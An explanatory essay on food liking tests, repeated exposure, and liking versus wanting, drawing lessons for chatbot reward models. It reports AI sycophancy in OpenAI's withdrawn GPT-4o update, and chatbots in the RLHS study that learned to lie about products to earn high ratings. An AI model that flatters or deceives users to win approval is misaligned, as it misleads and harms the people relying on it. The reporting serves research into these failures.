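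Among people who tried only the almond drink, overall liking was 6.1 in the laboratory and 6.5 at home on a nine-point scale, and the flavour ratings were 5.9 and 6.6. When the researchers combined the groups that had tried one, two or four drinks, the flavour rating was still higher at home, but the difference in overall liking was no longer significant. For the noodles, the setting had no significant overall effect.

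Only for the noodles did the number of products affect liking more than the setting did. The effect was stronger in the laboratory, where people tried all their samples in one session, than at home, where they tried one a day. Yoon and colleagues suggest that contrast with other samples, lingering flavours and tiring of similar tastes all played a part. They recommend home tests when a company wants to compare a few foods with complex flavours.

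These results don't isolate the effect of a full serving. In the laboratory, people received about 55 grams of noodles with some soup, while those at home received a whole packet and could cook it as they liked. The time of day probably differed too. *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls* (Lee and Lee, 2021) found that people testing six snacks at home preferred to eat them in the evening, outside the usual laboratory hours. Participants in the Korean noodle study also chose their own groups, so people who opted for home testing may have differed from the rest.

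Most of the earlier studies that Yoon and colleagues review did find an effect of setting, often with higher ratings at home. An equal rise for every product would not change which one is rated highest, but an unequal rise could. A mild drink might gain more than a sweet one, for example, if people tire of the sweetness by the end of the glass. Similarly, a reward model trained on first impressions will score AI answers wrongly if use raises people's opinion of some answers and lowers their opinion of others.

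### Köster's five fallacies

The psychologist Egon Peter Köster argued that food researchers often rely on mistaken ideas about the people they test. Köster (2003), in *The psychology of food choice*, describes five fallacies:

1. People are uniform.
2. They are consistent.
3. They make rational choices.
4. Their perception of a food matters more than their memory of it.
5. Objectively measurable variables can describe the situation in which they eat.

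A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everyone at all times, which relies on the first two assumptions. Anyone who thinks that copying a kitchen in a laboratory reproduces a meal at home is making the fifth. Two people at the same table may be in different situations if one is celebrating and the other is in a hurry. Monteleone (2024), commenting on the article in *You should read this! 2*, calls it an opinion paper but considers its criticisms still relevant.

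The fourth fallacy is the most relevant to when to ask for a judgement. A shopper chooses a yoghurt before opening it, so its taste can affect the choice only through memory and expectation. At the European Sensory Network's workshop on *The role of memory in food choice and liking*, E. H. Zandstra of Unilever distinguished the liking people report while eating from the liking they remember later. Remembered liking influences what they choose next. A person might rate a yoghurt 6 while eating it, remember it as an 8 because they ate it on holiday, and buy it again.

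People form most of these memories without trying. ESN's *Memory for Foods* describes how Jos Mojet and Köster therefore give people a food in conditions like those of everyday life, without drawing attention to its taste, and later test whether they think a sample is the same food. In several such experiments, people rejected slightly altered versions but recognised the original no better than chance. Food memory seems better at noticing a change than at identifying what someone ate before.

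This would fit the reaction to New Coke, although most protesters also knew about the change from the news. Brian Dyson, who ran Coca-Cola's US business, concluded that people had fallen in love with "the memory of old Coke". If he was right, the company had tested the wrong thing by asking which cup tasted better.

But Köster's argument is stronger as a claim about predicting choices than as one about what is good for people. Memory may determine which yoghurt someone buys, but the pleasure of eating it still depends on how it tastes. Likewise, a chatbot developer who wants people to return has reason to care about what they remember, but helping them also requires knowing whether the answer worked.

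### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

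Scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before the launch, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the positive results from users and launched it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

The launch began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour to change its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an opt-in trial phase for users to give feedback before a launch.

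In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The episode shows that immediate approval can look good while a chatbot gets worse. Users rated answers one at a time, but a compliment that is welcome once may be unsettling in every answer.

We can't tell whether the timing of the feedback was to blame. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of users and added fresher data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs data. It may have given that data too much weight, in which case the same thumbs collected a week later could have caused similar trouble. User feedback also helped OpenAI spot the problem within days, so quick reactions were informative when the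 company looked at more than whether people approved. We also don't know whether the people who pressed thumbs-up later regretted it.

### Training on simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing more directly. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. A chatbot can then earn a high rating by making people too optimistic.

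Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. An honest chatbot says so, the shopper buys nothing, and the benefit is 0. A dishonest one says that television A has 8K. If the shopper is 90% sure that this is true, and counts a suitable purchase as 1 and an unsuitable one as −1, the expected benefit is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the false answer would win 69% of immediate comparisons with the honest one. Once the shopper learns that the television lacks 8K, the false answer's value is −1 and it would win only 27%. A reward model would train the chatbot to lie if it were fitted to the immediate choices, and to be honest if it were fitted to the later ones.

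Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and sometimes harmful. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the chatbot gives advice, a real or simulated user makes a decision. A second AI model then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator sees it before judging the advice. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot's wording should not influence them, so the chatbot should gain nothing by making the outcome sound better than it will be.

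In the main experiments, an AI model played both the shopper and the judge, with 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. The researchers scored the true benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price. They put satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the results for one chatbot in the shopping task:

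| Training method | When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Separate reward model | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the simulated shoppers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. When the researchers used a smaller, less accurate AI model to simulate the outcomes, the true benefit with a separate reward model was still positive, at 0.12. This supports their claim that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate.

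Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test chatbots trained in the two ways, 100 for each type. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

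| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were nearly identical. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the second chatbot, even though its users did much better.

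The experiment covers a narrow kind of hindsight. Participants learned the outcome in the same session, so they had no time to forget the advice or use a product. The researchers also assigned their requirements for a television, so their own taste played no part. Only their knowledge of whether the chatbot had told the truth changed. The gain is therefore good evidence that learning the outcome helps people recognise false claims, but weaker evidence about answers that differ in tone or style, where there may be no single fact to reveal.

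### When hindsight is biased

A mathematical result in the paper shows how later information can improve feedback. It treats the user's total benefit as a sum over many steps, with each step worth a fixed fraction g of the one before. If the evaluator sees the first N steps after the advice, the unseen steps can change the difference between two options by at most

g^(N+1) × (highest benefit per step − lowest) / (1 − g)

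If a step is a day, g is 0.9 and the daily benefit ranges from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.4 with 30 days of it. The proof assumes that evaluators who see the outcomes choose between them by the Bradley-Terry rule, with no other bias, but people may judge advice less fairly than that after the event.

Outcome bias is a common error in which people judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what anyone could have known at the time. Suppose a chatbot recommends a laptop with a 5% chance of failure over one with a 20% chance. A buyer whose laptop fails may rate the advice badly, although it was sound. This does limited harm over many buyers, because the better advice still scores higher on average. If a working laptop counts as 1 and a failed one as −1, the recommended laptop averages 0.9 and the other 0.6.

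Averaging works less well for rare disasters, because comparisons record which option won but not by how much. Suppose advice to skip a backup saves time worth 1 point, but in 1 case out of 1,000 the user loses files worth 2,000 points. On average, the user is about 1 point worse off. But if each judge sees a single outcome, 999 of 1,000 see only the saved time, and advice to skip the backup wins about 73% of comparisons with advice to make one. A simulation could help by showing each judge the full range of outcomes.

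People can also learn more in hindsight about some decisions than others. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, as often happens in life. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to avoid a bad investment may never learn how much money they would have lost, so they may later rate the advice too low.

Faulty memory can also distort delayed ratings. In the choice-blindness experiment, people defended answers they had rejected moments before, so a rating given a month later may have little to do with what the chatbot said. The person may remember an enjoyable conversation, or blame the chatbot for their own mistake. Month-long chatbot trials allow real delays, but people also get used to the chatbot during that time.

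Developers could reduce these problems by showing people the original answer alongside the outcome. They could also ask separately whether the advice was reasonable at the time and whether it worked. To separate the effect of the outcome from that of the delay, they could ask people to rate the answer again after a week and tell only a randomly chosen group what happened. If ratings fell equally in both groups, knowing the outcome would not explain the drop.

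## How liking changes with repeated exposure

After a month with a new yoghurt or chatbot, people may rate it differently even if they have learned nothing new about its quality. Repeated contact can raise or lower liking through at least four processes:

| Process | What changes liking | Usual direction | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure effect | Contact alone | Up | Minutes to weeks |
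| Satiation | Recently eating the same food | Down, recovering with rest | Minutes to hours |
| Boredom | Many separate exposures | Down | Weeks to months |
| Learning from after-effects | Fullness, energy or sickness after eating | Up or down | One or more meals |

### Mere exposure

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc tested whether exposure alone makes people think better of something. He showed 72 people invented words, such as "nansoma" and "zabulon", for about two seconds at a time and had them say each word aloud. They saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. They also rated two words they had never seen.

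People guessed more positive meanings for words they had seen more often. Zajonc showed each word at every frequency, using different people for each, so the result was not due to the frequent words sounding nicer. All 12 words received higher average ratings after five or more showings than after two or fewer. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 2¹², or about 1 in 4,000.

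Practice in saying the words might have explained the result, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. Frequent showings improved the ratings of all but one character. In both experiments, each doubling of the number of showings added roughly the same amount to the rating. Exposure should therefore matter most for new things. If someone has seen a word 1,000 times, ten more showings increase the total by only 1%. Zajonc uses this to explain why another team didn't find the effect with ordinary English words.

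Zajonc's participants guessed at meanings instead of saying what they liked, but later researchers found similar effects on liking for drawings, photographs and music. A common explanation is that repeated items become easier to take in and people mistake this ease for liking. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which liking rose more when people also rehearsed the items mentally. The common explanation does not predict this additional increase.

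### Satiation within a meal

In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls et al., 1981), 32 students tasted eight foods and rated their pleasantness from −2 to +2. Each student then ate as much as they wanted of one food for lunch and rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the rating of the eaten food had fallen by an average of 0.97 points, compared with 0.27 for the other foods. After 20 minutes, the falls were 0.83 and 0.26. The pattern appeared for every food except roast beef.

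In another experiment, 24 students ate a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers and then received an unexpected second course. Those offered the other food ate about twice as many calories in the second course as those offered the same food again. The more a student's liking for a food had fallen during the first course, the less of it they tended to eat in the second.

Satiation can even depend on a food's appearance. In *How sensory properties of foods affect human feeding behavior* (1982), people ate chocolates of one colour and then found that colour less pleasant than the others, although the chocolates differed only in appearance.

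### Boredom over months

Boredom takes longer to develop. Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, studied 48 Ethiopian refugees at a camp in Sudan. Half had been eating the camp's millet pancakes, beans and milk for about six months, and half for two days. Everyone tasted these foods and three comparable ones from a local market, and rated each from −2 to +2.

The newcomers gave both the camp foods and the market foods a mean rating of about 1.3. The long-term residents also gave the market foods 1.3, but they gave the camp foods only 0.3. Both groups had eaten the camp foods for the previous two days, so satiation from recent meals does not explain the difference. The study compared different people instead of following the same people over time, but the two groups' matching ratings of the market foods suggest that the residents were not simply unhappier or stricter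 raters.

### Learning from after-effects

Zajonc's participants gained nothing from looking at the characters, whereas food affects the body after it is eaten. A drink that leaves someone feeling energetic may taste better the next time, and a food eaten shortly before an illness may taste worse. Rats quickly learn to prefer flavours paired with calories, but people seem to learn such links less readily.

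Learning to like a flavour because of its consequences differs from mere exposure, because changing the consequences should change what people learn. A company could test for this learning by giving two groups the same flavour with different amounts of energy. If liking rose equally in both groups, the energy would not explain the rise. Chatbot users may also come to like a style of answer because the advice worked, so a trial of repeated exposure needs to keep the usefulness of the answers constant.

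### Why simple things might fade and complex ones gain

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people like moderate stimulation, so they find things dull if they are too simple and unpleasant if they are too complex. Researchers have combined this with the idea that things seem less complex with familiarity. A person who tries a spicy stew for the first time may notice only a confusing mixture, but later recognise the cumin and the lime.

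We can turn the theory into a simple formula:

liking = 9 − (perceived complexity − preferred complexity)²

Suppose a person's preferred complexity is 5, and every ten exposures lower a food's perceived complexity by 1. A simple food starts at 5 and a complex one at 7:

| Exposures | Complexity of simple food | Liking | Complexity of complex food | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
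| 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

A company that tested the foods once would choose the simple one, although the person would prefer the complex one after 20 servings. Köster and Mojet (2016), in *Familiarity, monotony, or variety*, argue that new products with simple flavours win quick acceptance but soon become boring. The theory also predicts that liking for the complex food will eventually fall, once its perceived complexity drops below 5.

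In William Dember's "pacer" theory, experience with slightly more complex things also raises the level of complexity a person prefers. This rise produces the same gain in liking for the complex food, because the formula depends only on the gap between perceived and preferred complexity. The two explanations make different predictions about other foods. If a person's preferred level has risen, they should also like other complex foods more, including ones they have never tried.

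### Ten weeks of chicken, Quorn or tofu

Hoek, Elzerman and colleagues (2013), in *Are meat substitutes liked better over time*, tested repeated exposure in ordinary meals. They randomly assigned 89 non-vegetarians in the Netherlands to chicken, tofu or Quorn, a meat substitute made from fungus. Participants cooked their product at home twice a week for ten weeks, choosing the rest of the meal themselves, and rated the product from 0 to 100 each time. The packets had no labels, and nobody told participants that they were getting the same product throughout.

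Hoek and colleagues expected Quorn to do better over time than tofu, because it has a more complex, meat-like texture. They fitted a line to each person's ratings and counted any trend of at least 0.1 points per meal as a rise or fall:

| Product | Mean liking at first meal | Mean liking at last meal | People whose liking rose | People whose liking fell | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
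| Chicken | 81 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| Quorn | 60 | 54 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Tofu | 68 | 60 | 17 | 13 | 1 |

All three averages fell, yet most people in the tofu group came to like it more. This is possible if the decreases were larger than the increases. For example, if 17 people's ratings each rose by 10 points, the other 13 ratings that changed would have to fall by about 32 points each for the group's average to fall by 8. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that people get bored with tofu and would overlook those who came to like it more.

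However, a trend of 0.1 points per meal adds up to only about 2 points over the trial. If someone's liking stayed constant but their ratings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the method would classify them as rising or falling about 80% of the time. The individual counts therefore exaggerate how many people changed. The difference between products is better evidence, because equal noise would not make rises more common for tofu than for chicken. That difference may partly be due to chicken starting near the top of the scale, where it had little room to rise.

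By the end, the differences in liking between the products were no longer statistically significant. But the groups were small and chicken still scored 14 points higher than Quorn, so people may still have liked some products more than others.

Liking for the complete meal did not fall, whichever product it contained. People whose liking for the product fell more also switched more often between rice, potatoes, pasta and other accompaniments. Hoek and colleagues think these people were probably trying to relieve boredom. At home, people may therefore still like a meal that contains a product they have come to enjoy less.

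### How much individual paths vary

Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food*, looked for typical patterns in how liking changes without first averaging the results for each product. On six consecutive days, 45 male students tasted either six or eight drinks and rated them from 1 to 7. This gave 316 sets of ratings, each covering one person and one drink. A computer program then grouped similar sets.

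In 130 of the sets, liking stayed steady at a very low or very high level. In another 150, it fell by about 0.1 points a day, and in the remaining 36 it rose by about 0.3 points a day from a low starting point. Dalenberg and colleagues found five similar patterns in a separate five-day study of 53 people eating snacks.

Over the six days, the sets differed far more in overall liking than in how liking changed. One statistical component, which tracked how much the person liked the drink, accounted for 76% of the variation between sets, while another, which tracked whether liking rose or fell, accounted for 7%. The rising group is less certain than the stable ones, because it did not appear when the researchers used four groups instead of five.

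### A sports drink loses its lead

Repeated exposure may most easily reverse small differences between products. Levy and Köster had already found that choices shifted over repeated sessions while ratings showed no trend, and questioned whether first ratings predict later choices. Kinnear (2008), in *Sensory perception of different acidulants in flavoured sports drinks*, looked for a similar shift by having people rank drinks from most to least liked.

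Kinnear's trial used five versions of a lemon-and-lime drink that differed only in the acid that made them sour. According to FoodNavigator's *Repeated exposures may offer better measure of consumer liking*, a trained panel had reported no differences between the drink with citric acid, the usual ingredient, and the others. In the trial, 128 staff and students at the University of Pretoria ranked all five drinks in a laboratory once a week for three weeks. Between sessions, five groups each drank one version at home, a bottle a day for six days, and a control group received nothing.

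The citric acid drink had the best mean rank at first, 2.6 (1 is the most liked and 5 the least), but the worst by the last session, 3.4. If all 128 people ranked the drinks at random, the mean for each drink would usually fall within about 0.25 of 3, so neither result looks like chance.

Kinnear suggests that people became bored with the familiar acid and learned to like the unfamiliar ones. But the results for the separate groups do not fit this explanation well:

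| Drink taken home | People | Citric acid drink's rank, first session | Last session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citric acid | 20 | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Malic acid | 24 | 2.6 | 3.2 | +0.6 |
| Tartaric acid | 22 | 2.5 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Fumaric acid | 22 | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Mixture of acids | 21 | 2.5 | 3.8 | +1.3 |
| None | 19 | 2.4 | 3.9 | +1.5 |

Liking for the citric acid drink fell most among people who had received no drinks to take home. The groups were small, and the control group's ratings did not differ significantly between drinks at the last session. Still, there is no sign in the table that drinking the citric version at home caused the decline. Tasting all five drinks side by side on three occasions may have mattered more, perhaps by helping people notice small differences.

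The trial is also weak evidence for the complexity theory. Kinnear suggests that the fumaric acid drink gained in the full panel because its strong, lingering taste made it more complex. She suggests that the same taste became irritating to the group that drank it at home, who ended up liking it less than the malic acid drink. Nobody measured perceived complexity, so either result could fit the theory.

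Kinnear's practical conclusion does not depend on the cause. The company could not have predicted the final ranking from the first session.

### What children wanted and what they liked

Liem and Zandstra, in *Children's liking and wanting of snack products*, measured wanting separately from liking. In Istanbul, 242 children aged 7 to 12 completed their three-week trial. Some received the same snack every day, some chose daily from three flavours, and a control group received none between the first and last tests. The children rated how much they liked the snack on a five-point scale of faces, and said how much they wanted to eat it right then.

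Among the children who received snacks, wanting fell for every snack, but the change in liking depended more on the snack. Liem and Zandstra report that among children who ate the same snack every day, liking fell for large chocolate-hazelnut bars but stayed stable for small snacks, including chocolate-hazelnut ones. The result for the small chocolate-hazelnut snack is doubtful, though. The paper gives a test statistic of 2.49 for 41 children, which would normally correspond to a probability of about 0.02, but it reports 0.10. Liking for this snack may therefore have fallen too, as it did significantly among the children who could choose.

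Among the children who could choose, final liking for a snack was related to how often they had picked it, after accounting for initial liking, but initial liking was not. Liem and Zandstra conclude that changes in liking were the best predictor of choice, but they measured final liking after the children had made their choices, so choosing a snack often may have increased liking rather than resulted from it. The result also comes from only 37 children. To test whether changes in liking predict choice, researchers would need to measure the change during the first week and compare it with choices in the weeks after.

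### When liking or eating does not change

People can eat some foods repeatedly without coming to like them less. Sørensen, Wæhrens and Byrne (2015), in *Predicting and understanding long-term consumer liking of standard versus novel chocolate*, gave 95 Danes one of five chocolates daily for two weeks. Two were existing products, a 70% chocolate and one with liquorice, and three were new, including chocolates flavoured with beetroot. Liking did not change significantly for any of the five.

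The complexity theory did not help explain the results. Perceived complexity fell for the liquorice chocolate and the one with cinnamon and cardamom, then rose towards the end. Sørensen and colleagues suggest that chocolate is rewarding enough to keep liking stable, and conclude that a repeated test did not help predict how much people would like these products. However, the trial averaged 19 people per chocolate, so it could have missed modest changes.

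In another study, people did get bored of chocolate. Hetherington, Bell and Rolls (2000), in *Effects of repeat consumption on pleasantness, preference and intake*, had 21 volunteers eat chocolate or French fries every day for 15 days. The chocolate became less pleasant to them, but the fries did not. When they could eat as much as they wanted in the laboratory, however, they ate as much of each food as before.

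Boredom may still have affected their behaviour outside the laboratory, where they ate chocolate less often during the chocolate period. A person with a plate of chocolate in front of them may finish it out of habit, but choose something else at a shop. Similarly, people might keep writing messages of the same length to a chatbot after they have started to enjoy its answers less. The company might detect the change by checking how often they come back.

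The study also helps separate satiation from boredom, which need not change together. Chocolate became less pleasant from one day to the next over the 15 days, but the drop in pleasantness while eating it stayed about the same.

### What seems to separate the cases

Liking seems more likely to rise with repeated exposure when a food is unfamiliar. Kinnear describes an experiment by Patricia Pliner in which the more often people had tasted an unfamiliar fruit juice, up to 20 times, the more they liked it. The increase in liking for tofu fits this pattern better than it fits the complexity theory. Unfamiliarity is not enough, though, since liking for the new Danish chocolates did not rise.

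Foods rated high at first have more room to fall, and those rated low have more room to rise. Part of any such change is a statistical effect. If a food's first rating is unusually high by chance, the next will probably be lower even if nobody's liking has changed. A control group that rates the food at the beginning and end, without eating it in between, can show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

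Hoek and colleagues found no link between changes in liking and people's fear of new foods, desire for variety or previous experience with meat substitutes. Their participants were unusually willing to try new foods, so the result may not hold for more cautious eaters.

The effect of repeated exposure on children's liking may depend on the taste. *Sweet and sour preferences in young children and adults* (2004) reports an eight-day trial of sweet and sour orangeade with 59 children. The children came to like the sweet drink more, while their liking for the sour one stayed the same.

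The schedule of exposure also matters, but the trials varied too many things at once to isolate its effect. Six months of the same camp foods produced a large difference in liking, while two weeks of chocolate sometimes produced none. Varying the rest of the meal may protect against boredom, but letting people choose doesn't reliably help. Liem and Zandstra expected choice to slow the fall in liking, but the children who chose among flavours also tended to like the snacks less by the end.

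ESN's *Stability and Changes in Food Liking* describes tests of products from the former East and West Germany, in which preferences changed for about half the products. These results do not support Köster's conclusion that a new food tested in a single tasting has a 50% chance of success, because some changes may favour the new food and others may be too small to affect sales.

### Can a short test predict boredom?

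Companies would like to detect boredom without running a ten-week trial. In a boredom test, people taste the same product repeatedly over a short period, and researchers look for a decline in liking. *Dynamics of liking for flavoured crackers* (Porcherot and Issanchou, 1998) compared a laboratory boredom test with home use of five flavours of salty cracker, using a separate group of people for each.

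The laboratory test found no differences in how liking for the flavours changed, so it did not predict the significant rise in liking for one flavour at home. The rise was not related to the flavour's complexity. With five flavours and a 5% significance level, there is about a 23% chance of finding at least one change when none has occurred, so the rise is modest evidence against the laboratory test.

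With both methods, the most familiar and suitable flavours were always the most preferred. A short test may therefore be good enough for choosing a popular flavour, even if it cannot predict how liking will change.

Tasting something many times in an hour mainly produces satiation. Kinnear describes a study by Chung and Vickers in which liking for a less sweet tea rose until it matched liking for an optimally sweetened one. The amount of satiation in a single session did not predict this long-term change. Similarly, in laboratory work by Hetherington and colleagues, chocolate became more boring without becoming more satiating.

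Short tests can still detect unpleasant sensations that build up quickly. NutraIngredients' *Liquid supplements struggle in a boredom test* (2010) reports that unpleasant tastes and mouthfeel accumulated as people repeatedly consumed a vanilla nutrition drink. Some patients have to drink large amounts, so one pleasant sip is weak evidence that they will finish the prescription.

Moskowitz (2000), in *Engineering out food boredom*, asks people how interested they would be in a food if they had not eaten it for a given time. If someone says they would want one sauce again after a day but another only after a month, the answers suggest that their interest in the two sauces recovers at different rates. The method is quick, but it measures what people expect to want. To validate it, researchers would need to bring the same people back after those intervals and see what they chose.

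### From repeated foods to a chatbot's style

A chatbot's phrasing can recur even when users ask about different subjects, much as the tofu in the Dutch trial recurred while the rest of the meal changed. Users might tire of a stock opening sentence but remain satisfied with the answers as a whole. They might also grow used to an unfamiliar style and come to prefer it. The food trials give reasons to test for both effects, but they can't show which is more common with AI writing or images.

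Training could also change how quickly people tire of a style. Suppose a friendly opening adds 0.4 points to an answer's Bradley-Terry score when people first see it. About 60% would then choose that answer over an otherwise equal one. A chatbot trained on these choices would use the opening more often, so users could tire of it sooner. If its effect later fell to −0.4 points, only about 40% would choose the answer with the opening, but a reward model trained on first impressions would still reward it.

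To measure this, a developer could randomly assign people to chatbots that give equally useful answers in a constant or varied style. A control group would judge the same test answers without using either chatbot between tests. Month-long chatbot trials can track both liking and wanting, but the test answers need to stay the same. Otherwise, a fall in ratings could mean either that people had tired of the style or that the later answers were worse.

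## Liking and wanting in month-long chatbot trials

Researchers who follow chatbot users for several weeks can ask them separately how much they enjoy the chatbot and how much they want to keep using it. The two answers usually rise and fall together. The idea that liking and wanting can change independently grew out of research on rats and drug addiction.

### How wanting came apart from liking

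In the 1980s, most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and other rewards. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed it too. But this belief did not fit addiction, because drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should then enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug.

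Berridge measured pleasure in rats by their immediate reactions to a taste, such as licking their lips at something sweet. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food and worked harder for it. Blocking dopamine had the opposite effect, but neither change reliably altered the signs of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting. A sensitised person can therefore crave a drug long after it stops being pleasant.

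*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that people mostly want things in proportion to how much they enjoy them. Addiction is the best-known exception. Edmund Rolls proposes a rival theory in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, in which the same reward accounts for both the effort to get it and the pleasure of receiving it. He calls the separation of wanting from liking only "apparent".

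In people, researchers usually measure liking with ratings. They can measure wanting by observing choices and effort, or by asking, as Liem and Zandstra did with children and snacks. But wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense can be unconscious, according to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, so a questionnaire may miss it.

### Five versions of one chatbot

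In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate in ordinary chatbot users. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. About 90% finished the trial. Another 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer a follow-up survey about a month later.

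Everyone used the AI model Llama-3.1-70B in one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user.

A developer could produce a warm chatbot by instructing it to be friendly, but users can undo this by asking it to act more like a tool. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it chooses the next word. The researchers added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one of the middle layers:

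adjusted numbers = original numbers + m × steering vector

To find the vector, they collected thousands of conversations, each with a warm and a cold reply. They then used a method based on DPO to adjust the vector until adding it made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable. The five versions had m set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 was the unaltered model. Each participant kept the same version throughout.

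In a separate check with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with m, and the replies stayed coherent. But the model also became more sycophantic, and its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at m = −1.5 to 89% at m = 1.5. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of a friendly manner from those of agreeing with the user.

### What happened to liking

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the cold versions, and the rest came from the decline in the warm versions' ratings, which resembles the boredom people develop with foods.

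Over the month as a whole, people preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest one. Warmth made almost no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot, with an average gap of 0.2 points that did not change significantly over time.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy. The table shows how the gaps changed. We calculated the figures marked "about" from the trends in the paper:

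| Comparison | Rating | Gap in first session | Gap in twentieth session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm minus cold versions | Engaging | +11 | +4 |
| Emotional minus political topics | Likeable | +3.9 | about 0 |
| Emotional minus political topics | Engaging | +2.6 | about −1.6 |
| Emotional minus political topics | Helpful | about −1.7 | about −7 |

Emotional conversations were more engaging than political ones at first but seem to have ended slightly less engaging. This reversal is uncertain because the paper doesn't report a test of the difference on the last day. The growing gap in helpfulness also shows that first ratings of usefulness don't always last, although first ratings of warmth did.

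### Sadness when the conversations end

Kirk and colleagues used separation distress as a measure of wanting. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the chatbot.

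The rise in distress came mainly from the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants would have the chatbot back on Monday, but on the fourth they were about to lose it. Someone whose attachment had not changed could therefore have reported more sadness then. To check this, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their access would continue.

People can also be sad that something is over without craving it. A reader may be sorry to finish a good novel but feel no urge to read it again.

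The trial included one measure of behaviour, which was whether participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. This implies a rate of about 28% in the single-session group. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, and people who sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from those who sign up for a single chat. Within the month-long trial, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones.

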